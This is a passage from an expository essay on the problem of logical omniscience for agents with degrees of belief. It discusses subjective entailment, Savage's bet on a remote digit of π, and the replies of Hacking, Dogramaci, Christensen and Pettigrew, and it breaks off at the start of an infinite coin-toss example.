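# Logical omniscience and what follows from what for agents with degrees of belief

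## Probability, necessity and entailment for a single agent

An agent is logically omniscient when it is certain of every logical truth and never less confident of a conclusion than of a claim that entails it. No human comes close to this, but the standard mathematical theory of rational degrees of belief describes only such agents, and the standard logic of knowledge has a corresponding feature. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to respond to this mismatch, which is called the problem of logical omniscience.

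The problem bears on two older notions, necessity and entailment. Logicians define both without reference to anyone's opinions. A claim is logically necessary when it is true in every logically possible case, and one claim entails another when no such case makes the first true and the second false. But a person reasons from what she still takes to be possible, so some claims are settled for her, and some follow from others, in ways that logic alone does not fix. If she has degrees of belief, the obvious proposal is that a claim is necessary for her when its probability is 1, and that B follows from A for her when the probability of B given A is 1. This proposal works well in simple cases but fails in some others.

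### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum gives the example of being more confident than not that he will go in to his office the next day, though he would not go so far as to say he believes it. Bruno de Finetti defined a credence in 1937 as the rate at which a person would bet on the claim. Philosophers now tend to treat betting as only one of the things that go with a credence, partly because people bet inconsistently. A credence is also different from a belief about a probability because, as Titelbaum points out, a child can be more confident of one thing than of another without having any concept of probability.

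Credences form a probability function, written P, when they obey three axioms that go back to Andrei Kolmogorov:

- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B exclude each other.

Credences that obey all three are coherent, and probabilism is the view that rational credences must be coherent. For coherent credences, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, because A and not-A exclude each other and "A or not-A" is a logical truth. Since neither number is negative, neither can exceed 1.

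An agent also has credences on a supposition. She adds A for the moment to what she takes for granted and asks how confident she is of B in that light. The usual rule for this conditional credence is a ratio:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0.

When there are finitely many basic claims, weights on worlds can represent coherent credences, where a world is a consistent combination of truth and falsity for the basic claims. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The credence in any claim is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. Rudolf Carnap relied on the fact that every such set of weights yields coherent credences, and that all coherent credences over these claims come from some such set.

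The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a useful character for an example, a woman called Zoe who cannot see into a yard and wonders whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog. Suppose, going a little beyond the encyclopedia's story, that Zoe is certain the owner never lets the dog out while the hen is loose, and that her weights are these:

| World | Hen in the yard | Dog in the yard | Weight |
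|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| w2 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| w3 | no | yes | 0.3 |
| w4 | no | no | 0.2 |

Zoe's credence that there is a hen is 0.5, and her credence that there is a dog is 0.3. Her credence that there is no dog, given that there is a hen, is 0.5 divided by 0.5, which is 1. It is logically possible for a hen and a dog to be in the same yard, so the zero in the first row comes entirely from what Zoe thinks about the owner.

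### What the agent has not ruled out

A world is epistemically possible for an agent if it is a complete way things might be that she has not ruled out. For Zoe these are w2, w3 and w4. A claim is epistemically necessary for her if it is true in every one of them. These definitions are close to those in Bjerring's *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010). A natural third definition is that A subjectively entails B for an agent if no world epistemically possible for her makes A true and B false. "Subjective entailment" is a label of convenience, since the relation has no settled name.

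So for Zoe, "there is a hen" subjectively entails "there is no dog", although she is certain of neither. When she hears clucking, she rules out w3 and w4, leaving only w2, and both claims become epistemically necessary. Her credences should change to match. Under the usual rule, conditionalization, her new credence in each claim equals her old credence in it given what she has learned, so her credence in "there is no dog" rises from 0.7 to 1.

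Logical necessity does not change with an agent's evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives cases in which epistemic necessity differs from other kinds of necessity. Descartes might never have been born, so his existence was not metaphysically necessary, but it was epistemically necessary for Descartes himself. More important here, a claim can be necessary without being epistemically necessary. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is necessarily true if it is true and necessarily false if it is false. Both answers are still epistemically possible for someone with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Similarly, on Saul Kripke's view it is metaphysically necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because both are names for Venus, but a person who has never learned what the names stand for cannot rule out that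 they are two bodies.

Whether a claim is possible for an agent depends on what it takes for her to rule it out. Perhaps she has ruled out a claim only when she knows its negation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with the example of Sherlock Holmes, who knows that Irene Adler stole his pipe but has not concluded that someone stole it. It would then be possible for Holmes that nobody stole the pipe, but impossible that Adler did not. That seems wrong. Suppose instead that an agent has ruled out whatever is inconsistent with what she knows. This gives the right result for Holmes but the wrong one for Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematical falsehood is inconsistent with anything, so whichever of the conjecture and its negation is false would already be impossible for everybody.

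Bjerring takes a position in between. On his first formulation, a claim is epistemically necessary for an agent when she can easily come to know it from what she already knows. Holmes can easily come to know that someone stole the pipe, but a good mathematician who knows the axioms of number theory cannot easily come to know Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This definition matches ordinary judgement better than either extreme, but it depends heavily on what counts as "easily".

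### Certainty and the material conditional

Necessity and entailment for an agent can be defined by her probabilities rather than by worlds. On this proposal, A is necessary for her when P(A) = 1, and A entails B for her when P(B|A) = 1. We can call the latter state of mind "conditional certainty".

Take an agent with finitely many worlds who gives weight 0 to exactly those she has ruled out. For her the first candidate fits perfectly, because the weights of the worlds where A is true add up to 1 just when no remaining world makes A false. The second takes one more line. Every world where A is true either makes B true or makes it false, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Dividing through by P(A), which has to be positive, gives

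P(B|A) = 1 − P(A and not-B) / P(A).

The right-hand side equals 1 exactly when P(A and not-B) = 0, which means the agent assigns zero probability to every world where A is true and B is false. This is subjective entailment, and it is also certainty of the material conditional "A ⊃ B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. So in the finite case, when P(A) is positive, conditional certainty, certainty of the material conditional and subjective entailment are equivalent.

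Below certainty they come apart, sometimes by a long way. The general relation is

P(A ⊃ B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)).

Before the clucking, Zoe's credence in "dog ⊃ hen" is 0.7, because the material conditional is true wherever there is no dog. Her credence that there is a hen given that there is a dog is 0. The two are guaranteed to match only when the conditional credence is 1, so it would be a bad mistake to read one as the other. Replacing the material conditional with another kind of conditional does not solve the problem in general. David Lewis showed in 1976 that if conditional credences always equalled the probability of some indicative conditional, every claim would be probabilistically independent of every other, which is absurd.

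Certainty of a material conditional still constrains the agent's other credences. Titelbaum describes Bob, who is certain that A ⊃ B and twice as confident of A as of not-A. His credence must therefore be 2/3 in A and 1/3 in not-A. Since he gives no credence to "A and not-B", any credence he has in not-B must fall within the 1/3 he gives to not-A. So he can be at most one-third confident that B is false, even though the example doesn't specify his credence in B. When A subjectively entails B for an agent, her credences are constrained just as they would be if A ⊃ B were a theorem of logic.

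This kind of entailment does not require the claims to be related in content, though. Once Zoe is certain that there is no dog, every claim to which she gives positive credence subjectively entails that there is no dog, including claims about the weather in Lima. Logical entailment has the same oddity, since every claim logically entails every logical truth. The oddity is much more widespread in the subjective case, because an agent is certain of many things that are not logical truths. Relatedly, Titelbaum notes that an agent who is certain that two claims have the same truth-value can swap one for the other in any calculation of her credences, however different they are in meaning. A credence of zero in A and not-B does not show whether the agent has proved it impossible or has just heard something about a dog's owner.

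The exact match between necessity and probability 1 also depended on the weights. With infinitely many possibilities, an agent may give credence 0 to something she has not ruled out, so the match may no longer hold.

### How omniscience follows from the axioms

The first form of logical omniscience is simply the second axiom: a coherent agent has credence 1 in every logical truth.

For the second form, suppose that A logically entails B. Then A and not-B are mutually exclusive, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) by the third axiom. P(not-B) is 1 − P(B), and no credence exceeds 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) is at most 1. Therefore P(A) is at most P(B), so credence in a claim is never higher than credence in any of its logical consequences.

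The third form follows from applying the second twice. If A and B are logically equivalent, each entails the other, so neither can have a lower credence than the other, and their credences must be equal.

No step depends on whether the agent has noticed, or could have noticed, that A entails B. The words "logical truth" and "exclude each other" in the axioms refer to the logical facts, and her credences have to respect those facts however hard they are to discover. This is hard even in the simplest part of logic. A claim built from a hundred basic claims with "and", "or" and "not" is a logical truth if it is true under all 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) combinations of truth and falsity for those basic claims.

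Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, takes his examples from mathematics. He thinks it was not irrational, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, to be less than certain of it, or to be less confident of it than of the axioms of arithmetic. He adds that the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error. He illustrates equivalence with the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's Lemma, which are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory. A coherent agent who was certain of those other axioms would have had to give all three statements the same credence, even before mathematicians had proved them equivalent.

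A theorem of arithmetic need not be a logical truth in the strict sense. It follows logically from the axioms used to prove it, so an agent who doubts the axioms may coherently doubt the theorem. But hardly anyone who doubted Fermat's Last Theorem did so because they doubted the axioms, and coherence requires someone certain of the axioms to be certain of the theorem, just as if it were a logical truth.

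The table of worlds gives the same result more directly. Each row is a logically consistent combination, so a logical truth is true in every row and has all the weight. Bjerring makes the corresponding point without numbers. If all logical truths must be true in every world, then no agent has an epistemically possible world where one fails, so every logical truth is epistemically necessary for every agent. That is why many who want to model ordinary reasoners add impossible worlds, where logic or arithmetic may fail.

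### Knowledge, and how it differs from certainty

Jaakko Hintikka met the same difficulty in the logic of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) he proposed, in effect, that an agent knows A when A is true in every world compatible with her information. If A logically entails B, then B is also true in all those worlds, so she knows B. Hintikka's closure principle states this generally, that an agent knows whatever follows logically from what she knows. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) sets out seven conditions called logical omniscience and finds this one the strongest.

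Hintikka was aware that people do not know everything that follows from what they know. He argued that if someone says she knows the premises, and could be brought to see that B follows by an argument she would accept, she cannot defensibly go on saying that she does not know whether B. Roderick Chisholm replied that her report may be true, and that the fault, if there is one, lies in her failure to draw the conclusion. Jago adds that some agents would never accept the argument, because it is too long for them to take in or because they reject a rule of logic it uses. If the definition of "indefensible" requires only that a proof exist, and not that the agent would accept it, then the word just means that B follows from the premises, which does not explain why a person who knows them should count as knowing B. This objection seems right, and by 1975 Hintikka himself had given up the assumption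 that every epistemically possible world is logically possible.

A weaker principle, that knowledge is closed under *known* entailment, is easier to accept. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* defines it, an agent knows everything that she knows to follow from something else she knows. Some philosophers reject even this, but it does not imply that anyone knows theorems that nobody has proved.

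The closure principle for knowledge and the rule for credences are alike for a single premise but differ for many. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, a coherent agent's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99. Together those hundred claims entail that no ticket wins, and her credence in that is 0. The axioms guarantee only that her doubt about a conclusion will not exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. Only premises held with certainty can be combined without limit, which makes it tempting to identify what an agent knows with what has probability 1 for her.

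*From Potential to Actual Knowledge* (Wójcik 2025) starts with a model that has finitely many states of equal weight. The probability of a claim for an agent is the share of the states open to her in which the claim is true. Whatever she knows is true in all of those states, so it has probability 1. But she can be certain of A without being certain that she knows A, as Wójcik shows with an example from Timothy Williamson. An agent is in a state from which n states are open to her, including her own. A is true in all n, so she knows A and it has probability 1 for her. From each of the other states, however, a further state is open in which A is false, so in those states she would not know A. The probability that she knows A is therefore only 1/n. Wójcik considers this a defect and changes the model to prevent it.

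The difference between certainty and knowledge is clearer outside the models, because people are often certain of falsehoods but cannot know them. If the owner has been careless and the dog is out with the hen, then the world Zoe gave weight 0 is the actual one, and her certainty was not knowledge. So when an agent is described only by her credences, saying that she has "ruled out" a world can mean only that she is certain it is not actual. The term has a stricter meaning for knowledge, since what a person knows can never rule out the actual world.

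It is less clear whether someone can know a thing without being certain of it. Bjerring says he has excellent reasons to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, but would refuse to bet his laptop and all its contents against a penny that the theorem is true. He would happily take any such bet that his bicycle is not red and blue all over. Many philosophers hold that people know things on evidence that falls short of proof, and on that view Bjerring may well know the theorem with a credence below 1. Others find "I know that I own a cat, but I might not own one" close to contradictory. If knowledge allows some doubt, P(A) = 1 is too strict a test for it. The test is also too lax, since an agent can be certain of a falsehood.

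Three questions remain open. The first is whether rationality requires coherence, or the logical omniscience that comes with it, of a person with a finite mind and limited time, or whether she may reasonably be unsure of something that logic or arithmetic settles. The second is about conditional certainty, which coincides with subjective entailment when P(A) is positive and there are finitely many worlds. It may not amount to entailment when those conditions fail, or when the agent's certainty has nothing to do with any connection between A and B. The third is what knowledge of arithmetic requires. The correct answer to Goldbach's conjecture is necessarily true, but that alone does not mean anybody knows it. It is unclear whether knowing it also requires a proof, the ability to produce one, or the word of somebody who has checked.

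## A bet on a remote digit of π, and whether rationality demands the answer

Arithmetic fixes every decimal digit of π. An agent who is certain of the axioms can therefore coherently assign only probability 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular digit is 7, however remote the digit. Leonard Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, thought this was a defect in a theory he had done much to build. A person who must risk money on a remote digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he had no proof.

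Suppose someone offers Zoe one free guess at a digit of π that nobody has yet computed, with a prize of $10 if she is right. She has no reason to favour any of the ten digits, so she gives each a credence of 1/10, and the guess is worth 1/10 × $10 = $1 to her. She could rent a computer and find the digit for $50, but even though she would be sure to win the $10, she would lose $40 overall, so she should just guess.

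Now suppose the digit is in fact a 7. The only coherent credences for someone certain of the axioms are 1 in 7 and 0 in each of the other nine digits, so Zoe's even spread violates the theory. Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't tell her to compute anything. It only tells her to be certain of 7, and she could comply by becoming certain of 7 on a whim. That would be coherent but foolish, whereas the even spread is incoherent and looks sensible. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, makes the same judgement about the trillionth digit, where a credence of 1/10 that it is a 2 seems to him perfectly rational. (Computers passed the trillionth digit in 2002, so his example now works only for people who have not looked it up.)

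### Hacking's reply

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking took up Savage's complaint the same year Savage made it. He separated three reasons why a person may not know an answer that logic or arithmetic determines. She may know an algorithm that takes too much work to run, as with the digit of π. There may be no known algorithm. Or the question may be undecidable, so nobody will ever find an algorithm for it.

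Savage's talk of cost fits only the first of these, because where there is no algorithm, there is no computation to pay for. Undecidability arises even in pure logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can sort all the claims of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", into logical truths and the rest. Every logical truth has a proof, so a systematic search will eventually find one. But if a claim has no proof, the search may go on forever, and the searcher never reaches a point at which she can safely give up.

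One of Hacking's examples was whether the run 777 occurs anywhere in π. Someone who checks digit by digit will eventually find the run if it is there, and will go on checking forever if it isn't. Four sevens in a row begin at the 1,589th decimal place, and the early computer ENIAC had calculated more than 2,000 places in 1949. The question was therefore no longer open when Hacking wrote, although it still works as an example of something that a particular person may not know. A person can also have good evidence about such a question without knowing the answer. If the digits of π behave like random draws, the chance that 777 is missing from the first 10,000 places is only about 1 in 8,000. Nobody has proved that they do, but a person who had seen how evenly the early digits are spread could reasonably have been almost certain, before looking, that she would find the run.

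Hacking also compared a person guessing the answer to a sum in binary arithmetic with a person guessing a fact about the London Underground. The first could find out with a pencil, and the second with a map. We don't call the second person irrational for being unsure before she looks at the map. It is hard to see why the first should have to be certain before he does the sum, when the two differ only in how they would find out.

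The main opposing argument was about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person's credences make individually acceptable to her but that together lose her money in every possible case. Zoe's credence that the digit is a 7 is 1/10, so she should be willing to sell, for $1 or a little more, a ticket that pays $10 if it is. The digit is a 7 in every logically possible world, so she loses about $9 in all of them, and this single bet is a Dutch book against her.

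Hacking's objection was that a bet pays only when somebody finds out the answer. If nobody ever computes the digit, the ticket never pays and Zoe keeps the dollar, so there is no guaranteed loss. This objection is strong for questions that nobody can settle, but weaker for Savage's digit, because a bookmaker could stick to digits that somebody is about to compute. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, regards a second point as Hacking's real insight. The argument needs a loss in every possible world, and somebody has to say which worlds count. Zoe has not ruled out that the digit is a 3, and if it is, she makes a dollar on the ticket. A bookmaker who has already computed the digit can be sure of beating her, but a man who bets on a race after hearing the result can also be sure of winning, and we don't conclude that the people he bets with are irrational.

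Suppose instead that Zoe gave each of the ten digits a credence of 0.08 and sold a ticket on each for 80 cents. She would take in $8 and pay out $10 whichever digit turned out to be correct. She would lose in every case she has left open, and she could foresee this without a computer because she knows that exactly one digit stands at each place, so the Dutch book argument still works against this mistake.

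Hacking weakened the axioms to match. Dogramaci paraphrases the result as two rules: a person must give a logical truth a credence of 1 when she *knows* that it is a logical truth, and must add her credences in two claims when she *knows* that they exclude each other. These rules require Zoe's ten credences to sum to 1, but they don't require her to give 7 a credence of 1. Hacking called the worlds that are epistemically possible for a person "personally possible". Nine of the ten that Zoe leaves open are impossible worlds, because arithmetic fails in them.

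### Omniscience as an ideal

Other philosophers accept that nobody fully obeys the axioms but keep them as an account of ideal rationality. Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal rationality". In the first, the theory ignores the limits on people's memory, time and speed, as a physicist might ignore friction. This makes the theory easier to use but gives no reason to believe its odd results. In the second, an ideally rational person is one who never breaks a rule of rationality. Defenders of omniscience tend to mean this, so they need to name a rule that Zoe breaks. She does break the rule "Calculate faster!", but Dogramaci says that this rule describes an ideal calculator and has nothing to do with rationality. He admits that he has no deeper argument for this and is relying on our grasp of the concept.

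David Christensen tried to supply a better rule in his 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place*. He was answering the complaint that requiring a rational person to know every logical truth is as absurd as requiring them to know every truth about the weather. In his example, two people, Cherry and Kelly, are both rightly confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near a grizzly cub, while Cherry has no idea whether Kelly is near one. Neither is confident that Kelly is in danger. Cherry's reasoning is fine, but Kelly is making a serious mistake. Christensen argued that removing every mistake of this sort leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience. We can call this an ideal without blaming anybody for falling short of it, just as we can say that Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal chess.

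Kelly has failed to make one simple inference. If rationality requires every simple inference, then it also requires omniscience about first-order logic, because logicians have systems of deduction that use only simple steps and still reach every first-order consequence. A person who accepts some premises but not a distant consequence must have left out a simple step, which by assumption rationality required. The same argument applies to Zoe's digit, because computing it is a very long series of easy steps.

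Dogramaci replies with an idea from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Harman thought that a sensible person avoids cluttering her mind. Anyone who believes that birds fly could infer that birds fly or the moon is cheese, but drawing such inferences all day would be worse than useless. On Harman's view, as Dogramaci develops it, a person has to believe a consequence of what she knows only if it is simple or she recognises it, and only if she is interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and it follows in one step from what she knows that she is, so she has to believe it. Most theorems don't meet these conditions. Dogramaci also thinks this undermines the comparison with chess, since a player must move on every turn, while a believer can often leave a question alone.

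I think this refutes the idea that a rational person must *have* an opinion about every logical truth. It helps much less with Savage's case. Zoe is interested in the digit because $10 depends on it, and the offer of a guess forces her to assign some confidence to the possible answers, so she is in the same position as the chess player. On Dogramaci's account, she is excused because the answer is neither a simple consequence of what she knows nor a consequence she recognises.

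A defender of omniscience can press this point. Each step of the computation is simple, and unlike a mathematician hunting for a proof, Zoe can find out in advance which steps would give her the digit. So if she ought to care about the digit, the defender can argue, she ought to care about the steps too. The natural answer is that she shouldn't, because the steps would cost her $50 and the prize is $10. Dogramaci can give this answer, since he allows that the "ought" in "ought to be interested" may be prudential. But this answer relies on the cost of thinking rather than on avoiding clutter.

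The simple-steps argument has another weakness when applied to credence. Someone who knows that she slips about once in every thousand steps should give herself only about a 14% chance of getting through two thousand steps without a slip. She would therefore be unwise to be certain of the result, even if every step looked fine as she took it. Christensen could say that the slips are themselves failures of rationality, and that an ideal reasoner has none to worry about. That seems right as a description of his ideal, but it makes the ideal a poor guide to what anyone else should believe.

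In 2015, Declan Smithies used the notion of justification to argue for omniscience. A person can have good support for a belief that she does not hold, or that she holds for a bad reason. In Dogramaci's example, someone reads a study showing that coffee is good for you, ignores it, and believes the same thing out of wishful thinking. The study supports her belief, but she doesn't hold it rationally. Smithies claimed that the logical facts themselves give everyone this kind of support for every logical truth. He then assumed that an ideally rational person believes whatever she has sufficient support for believing.

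Dogramaci rejects that assumption. He says that having support for a belief permits you to hold it but doesn't require you to. He is willing, with some discomfort, to grant Smithies the first claim, but I think he concedes too much. Suppose that Zoe has sufficient support for being certain that the digit is a 7. It is then not enough to say that she may decline to form a belief, because she has a credence of 1/10, and we need to explain why she is permitted to have it. The obvious explanation is that 1/10 fits the evidence she actually has. A defender of her credence does better to deny that a fact of arithmetic supports anything for a person who has no access to it.

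In 1998 James Joyce introduced what is now the most popular argument for coherence, which measures credences by their distance from the truth. A common measure counts truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, squares the gap between each credence and the truth, and adds up the squares, so lower scores are better. If the digit is a 7, Zoe's even spread scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, while certainty of 7 scores 0. If only logically possible worlds count, the digit is a 7 in all of them, so certainty of 7 scores better than Zoe's credences in every world and she is irrational.

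Dogramaci replies only that accurate attitudes and rational ones are different things. A person who has never seen a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be accurate if she believed it, but not necessarily rational. This is true, but it leaves the accuracy argument looking like a trick, when it does seem to show something about people whose credences don't add up. Pettigrew explains what it shows by counting all the worlds that are open to the agent. If Zoe gave each digit a credence of 0.08, she would score 0.92² + 9 × 0.08² = 0.904 whichever digit was right, which is worse than the 0.9 she would score with the even spread. But no other set of credences beats the even spread in all ten cases. If she moved to 0.19 for the 7 and 0.09 for each of the others, she would score 0.729 if the digit was a 7, and 0.929 if it was anything else.

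We can represent each open world by a list of 1s and 0s that records whether each claim is true there. Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's credences are a weighted average of these lists exactly when no other credences are more accurate in every open world. Predd and colleagues later generalised his theorem to other measures of accuracy. Having credences that are a weighted average of the lists also protects her from Dutch books. Pettigrew makes this his basic requirement on rational credences and calls it Personal Probabilism. If the open worlds are all the logically possible ones, the requirement is equivalent to the ordinary probability axioms.

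### Norms tied to what one can know

Dogramaci's own theory starts from Hacking's and changes "know" to "can know", meaning roughly that the person is in a position to know. If the rules applied only to what she already knew, she could escape them by refusing to believe anything. He assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step but can't know a remote theorem without a proof. With Harman's condition added, his rules in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* are these, where "considered" includes what she ought to have considered:

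- If she has considered A and can know A, her credence in A should be 1.
- If she has considered A and B and can know that they are not both true, her credence in "A or B" should be the sum of her credences in each.
- If she has considered A and B and can know that it is not the case that A is true and B false, her credence in B should be at least as high as her credence in A.
- If she has considered a set of claims and can know that exactly one is true, her credences in them should sum to 1.

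None of these mentions logic. The third requires only knowledge of a material conditional, whether the person got it from a proof or from a remark about a dog's owner. So her credences have to respect a relation very like subjective entailment, except that she must be in a position to *know*, and not just be certain, that A is not true with B false.

The first rule is the hardest to accept. It requires a credence of 1 in anything a person can know, and Dogramaci accepts that this includes the fact that she has hands. If someone can know Fermat's Last Theorem by reading in a reliable book that it is true, the rule requires her to be certain of it. Yet Dogramaci himself wonders whether a little doubt about the theorem is irrational even now. He could deny that testimony gives knowledge here, which would mean that very few people know the theorem. Or he could allow that knowledge is compatible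 with a credence slightly below 1, but then the first rule would have to change. I find the second option more plausible.

Dogramaci thinks that such rules are incomplete in any case, because they describe only where a person's credences should end up. A full theory must also say how she may reason her way there, so he adds rules for reasoning over time. If a person can know that A is not true while B is false, and she is less confident of B than of A, she must raise her credence in B or lower her credence in A, and she must do it *on the basis of* that knowledge. A detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder should revise his credences in each one's guilt until they sum to 1, and he should do so because he knows this. Someone who reached the same credences through superstition would satisfy the earlier rules but would not be reasoning well.

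This fits mathematics well. Lagrange's four-square theorem says that every natural number is the sum of four squares. According to Dogramaci, a person who knows the axioms of arithmetic can't rationally infer the theorem from them in one leap, but she can work up to it in small steps or trust someone who has. She may then forget the proof and remain confident in the theorem. Dogramaci is even open to the idea that a creature who kept following the right rules without error would end up with credences that obey the probability axioms. Logical omniscience would then be the eventual result of reasoning without stopping, but nobody would be required to have reached it already.

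The rules don't specify how much to change each credence. The detective knows that his credences in the butler and the maid must add up to 1, but if they currently add up to 0.8, the rule doesn't determine how to divide the missing 0.2 between them. If he learns something new about how two claims are related, he will also want to know how it affects his other opinions.

### How to update on a logical discovery

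On Pettigrew's theory, all learning, logical or otherwise, consists in ruling out worlds. A person can do this by working through a truth table or by looking out of the window. If she discovers that a claim she already had a credence in is true, she should conditionalize on it as usual. But sometimes her discovery rules out worlds without matching any claim she had a credence in, so she has nothing to conditionalize on.

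In Pettigrew's example, the ordinary requirements of coherence come to apply gradually as an agent learns. She has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". Before she notices this, all eight combinations of truth and falsity are open to her, and any credences are permissible, including a lower credence in C than in A. Once she notices it, only four combinations remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If she later discovers that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal the sum.

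Pettigrew uses a rule called superconditioning to find an agent's new credences after a discovery. The agent finds weights on her open worlds that reproduce her present credences, deletes the worlds that the discovery rules out, and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose she already knows what C means, and her credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". She then learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true.

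| Possibility | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Her new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B, and 7/10 in "A or B". She has the same reason as before to follow the rule. If her plan for responding to discoveries doesn't have this form, a bookmaker can set up bets before and after the discovery that lose her money in every world she began with, and some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate in all of those worlds.

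In this example the credences fix the weights, so the rule gives a definite answer, but often they don't. Suppose the earlier agent, who hasn't noticed what C says, gives A, B and C a credence of 1/2 each. Putting half the weight on "all three true" and half on "all three false" reproduces her credences. When she notices that C is "A or B", she can rule out neither possibility, so all three credences stay at 1/2. But she could equally put half the weight on "A and C true, B false" and half on "B true, A and C false". Noticing what C says then rules out the second of these, and she becomes certain that A is true and B is false. Both responses obey the rule, but the second is clearly unreasonable, because learning what a sentence says gives her no reason to become certain of A. So Pettigrew's rule excludes some bad plans for logical learning but allows others that are just as bad.

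Dogramaci has a different worry about theories of this type. He raised it against doxastic probabilism, a closely related theory that allows for doubt about logic itself. If the requirements depend only on what a person hasn't ruled out, she may never be able to break them, since any odd credence could be a sign that she has left some odd world open. Pettigrew answers that ruling out a world and setting a credence are separate processes. For example, he has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails. If a malfunction still left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be irrational by his own standard. This answer seems good as long as we can tell what a person has ruled out without looking at her credences.

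It is less clear that Pettigrew's standard is easy to meet. He says that a claim can't become true in all of a person's open worlds without her realising it. But Kelly, who is near the bear cub, has ruled out worlds where people near grizzly cubs are safe and worlds where she isn't near one. No world is left in which she is safe, yet she hasn't realised that she is in danger. Pettigrew could insist that worlds where she is safe stay open until she puts the two facts together. But then he needs to explain what she had ruled out beforehand, since each fact seemed to exclude every world in which it was false.

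### When it is worth working out

A theory that permits ignorance may seem to permit laziness, since Kelly might say that she hasn't done the inference. Hacking answered this objection in 1967, and Pettigrew develops his answer, which uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. Suppose a person has to choose between some options and can first learn something that might bear on the choice. If learning it takes no money, time or effort, then given her current beliefs and values she can expect to do at least as well by learning it as by not learning it, and strictly better if there is some chance that it will change her choice. If learning it does take any of these, she should learn it whenever the expected improvement is greater than what she gives up.

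A guess is worth $1 to Zoe. If she knew the digit, she would collect $10 for sure, so knowing it is worth $9 more than guessing. At $50 the computation would be a waste of money, as Savage thought. If somebody offered to run it for $2, she would be irrational to guess. Her credence of 1/10 is fine at either price until she learns the answer, but when the price is low we can criticise her decision not to find out.

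The theorem also has a version for accuracy. Zoe expects her even spread to score 0.90 for inaccuracy and expects to score 0 once she knows the digit. Whether that improvement is worth $50 depends on how much she cares about being right for its own sake, which Pettigrew leaves to the individual.

This principle covers a range of cases without sorting logical truths into the obvious and the subtle. Pettigrew thinks he would himself be irrational to doubt De Morgan's laws, which say how "not" interacts with "and" and "or", because he has taught them for years and can prove them with almost no effort. A student who has just met truth tables would need more effort, so the same doubt may be reasonable in her. The principle also gives the right verdict in the bear cub case, since Kelly's inference would take her a second and might save her life.

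However, the theorem assumes that the person can already weigh up the benefit of thinking. Zoe can do this in her head, but a mathematician who wonders whether to spend another year on Goldbach's conjecture has to estimate how likely she is to succeed, and that estimate takes work too. She could ask whether *that* work is worth doing, and so on without end. I suspect that this regress is close to the paradox Savage had in mind. It doesn't refute Pettigrew's principle as a way of judging people's decisions about what to work out, but it means that nobody can follow the principle by always calculating first. In practice, people have to stop somewhere and go by habit or a rough feeling for what is likely to be worth the effort.

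More than one set of weights may fit a person's credences, and the thinking may be worth the effort on some sets but not on others. Pettigrew says that the person is irrational to skip the thinking only if it is worthwhile on every set that fits. This standard is lenient, and it will excuse some people whose credences in a few scattered claims do little to constrain their other opinions.

Pettigrew's account also partly supports the defenders of omniscience. If an agent could do all logical reasoning instantly and without effort, the expected benefit would always justify the reasoning, so she should be logically omniscient. Gathering evidence about bears and dogs would still take her time and effort, so she would have no general duty to know everything about them. Christensen and Smithies wanted this difference between logic and ordinary facts, but here it comes from the time and effort each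 requires. Logical omniscience also requires more than effortless steps. These would be enough to find Savage's digit, since that computation ends, but to settle an undecidable question, where the search for a proof may never end, the agent would also have to be able to finish infinitely many steps.

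## An endless run of heads, and whether conditional certainty is entailment

Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Let A be "the first toss lands heads" and B be "some later toss lands tails". Zoe is certain that the coin is fair and that no toss affects any other, so her credence in A is 1/2. To find her credence in B given A, we can use the formula from the finite case:

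P(B|A) = 1 − P(A and not-B) / P(A).

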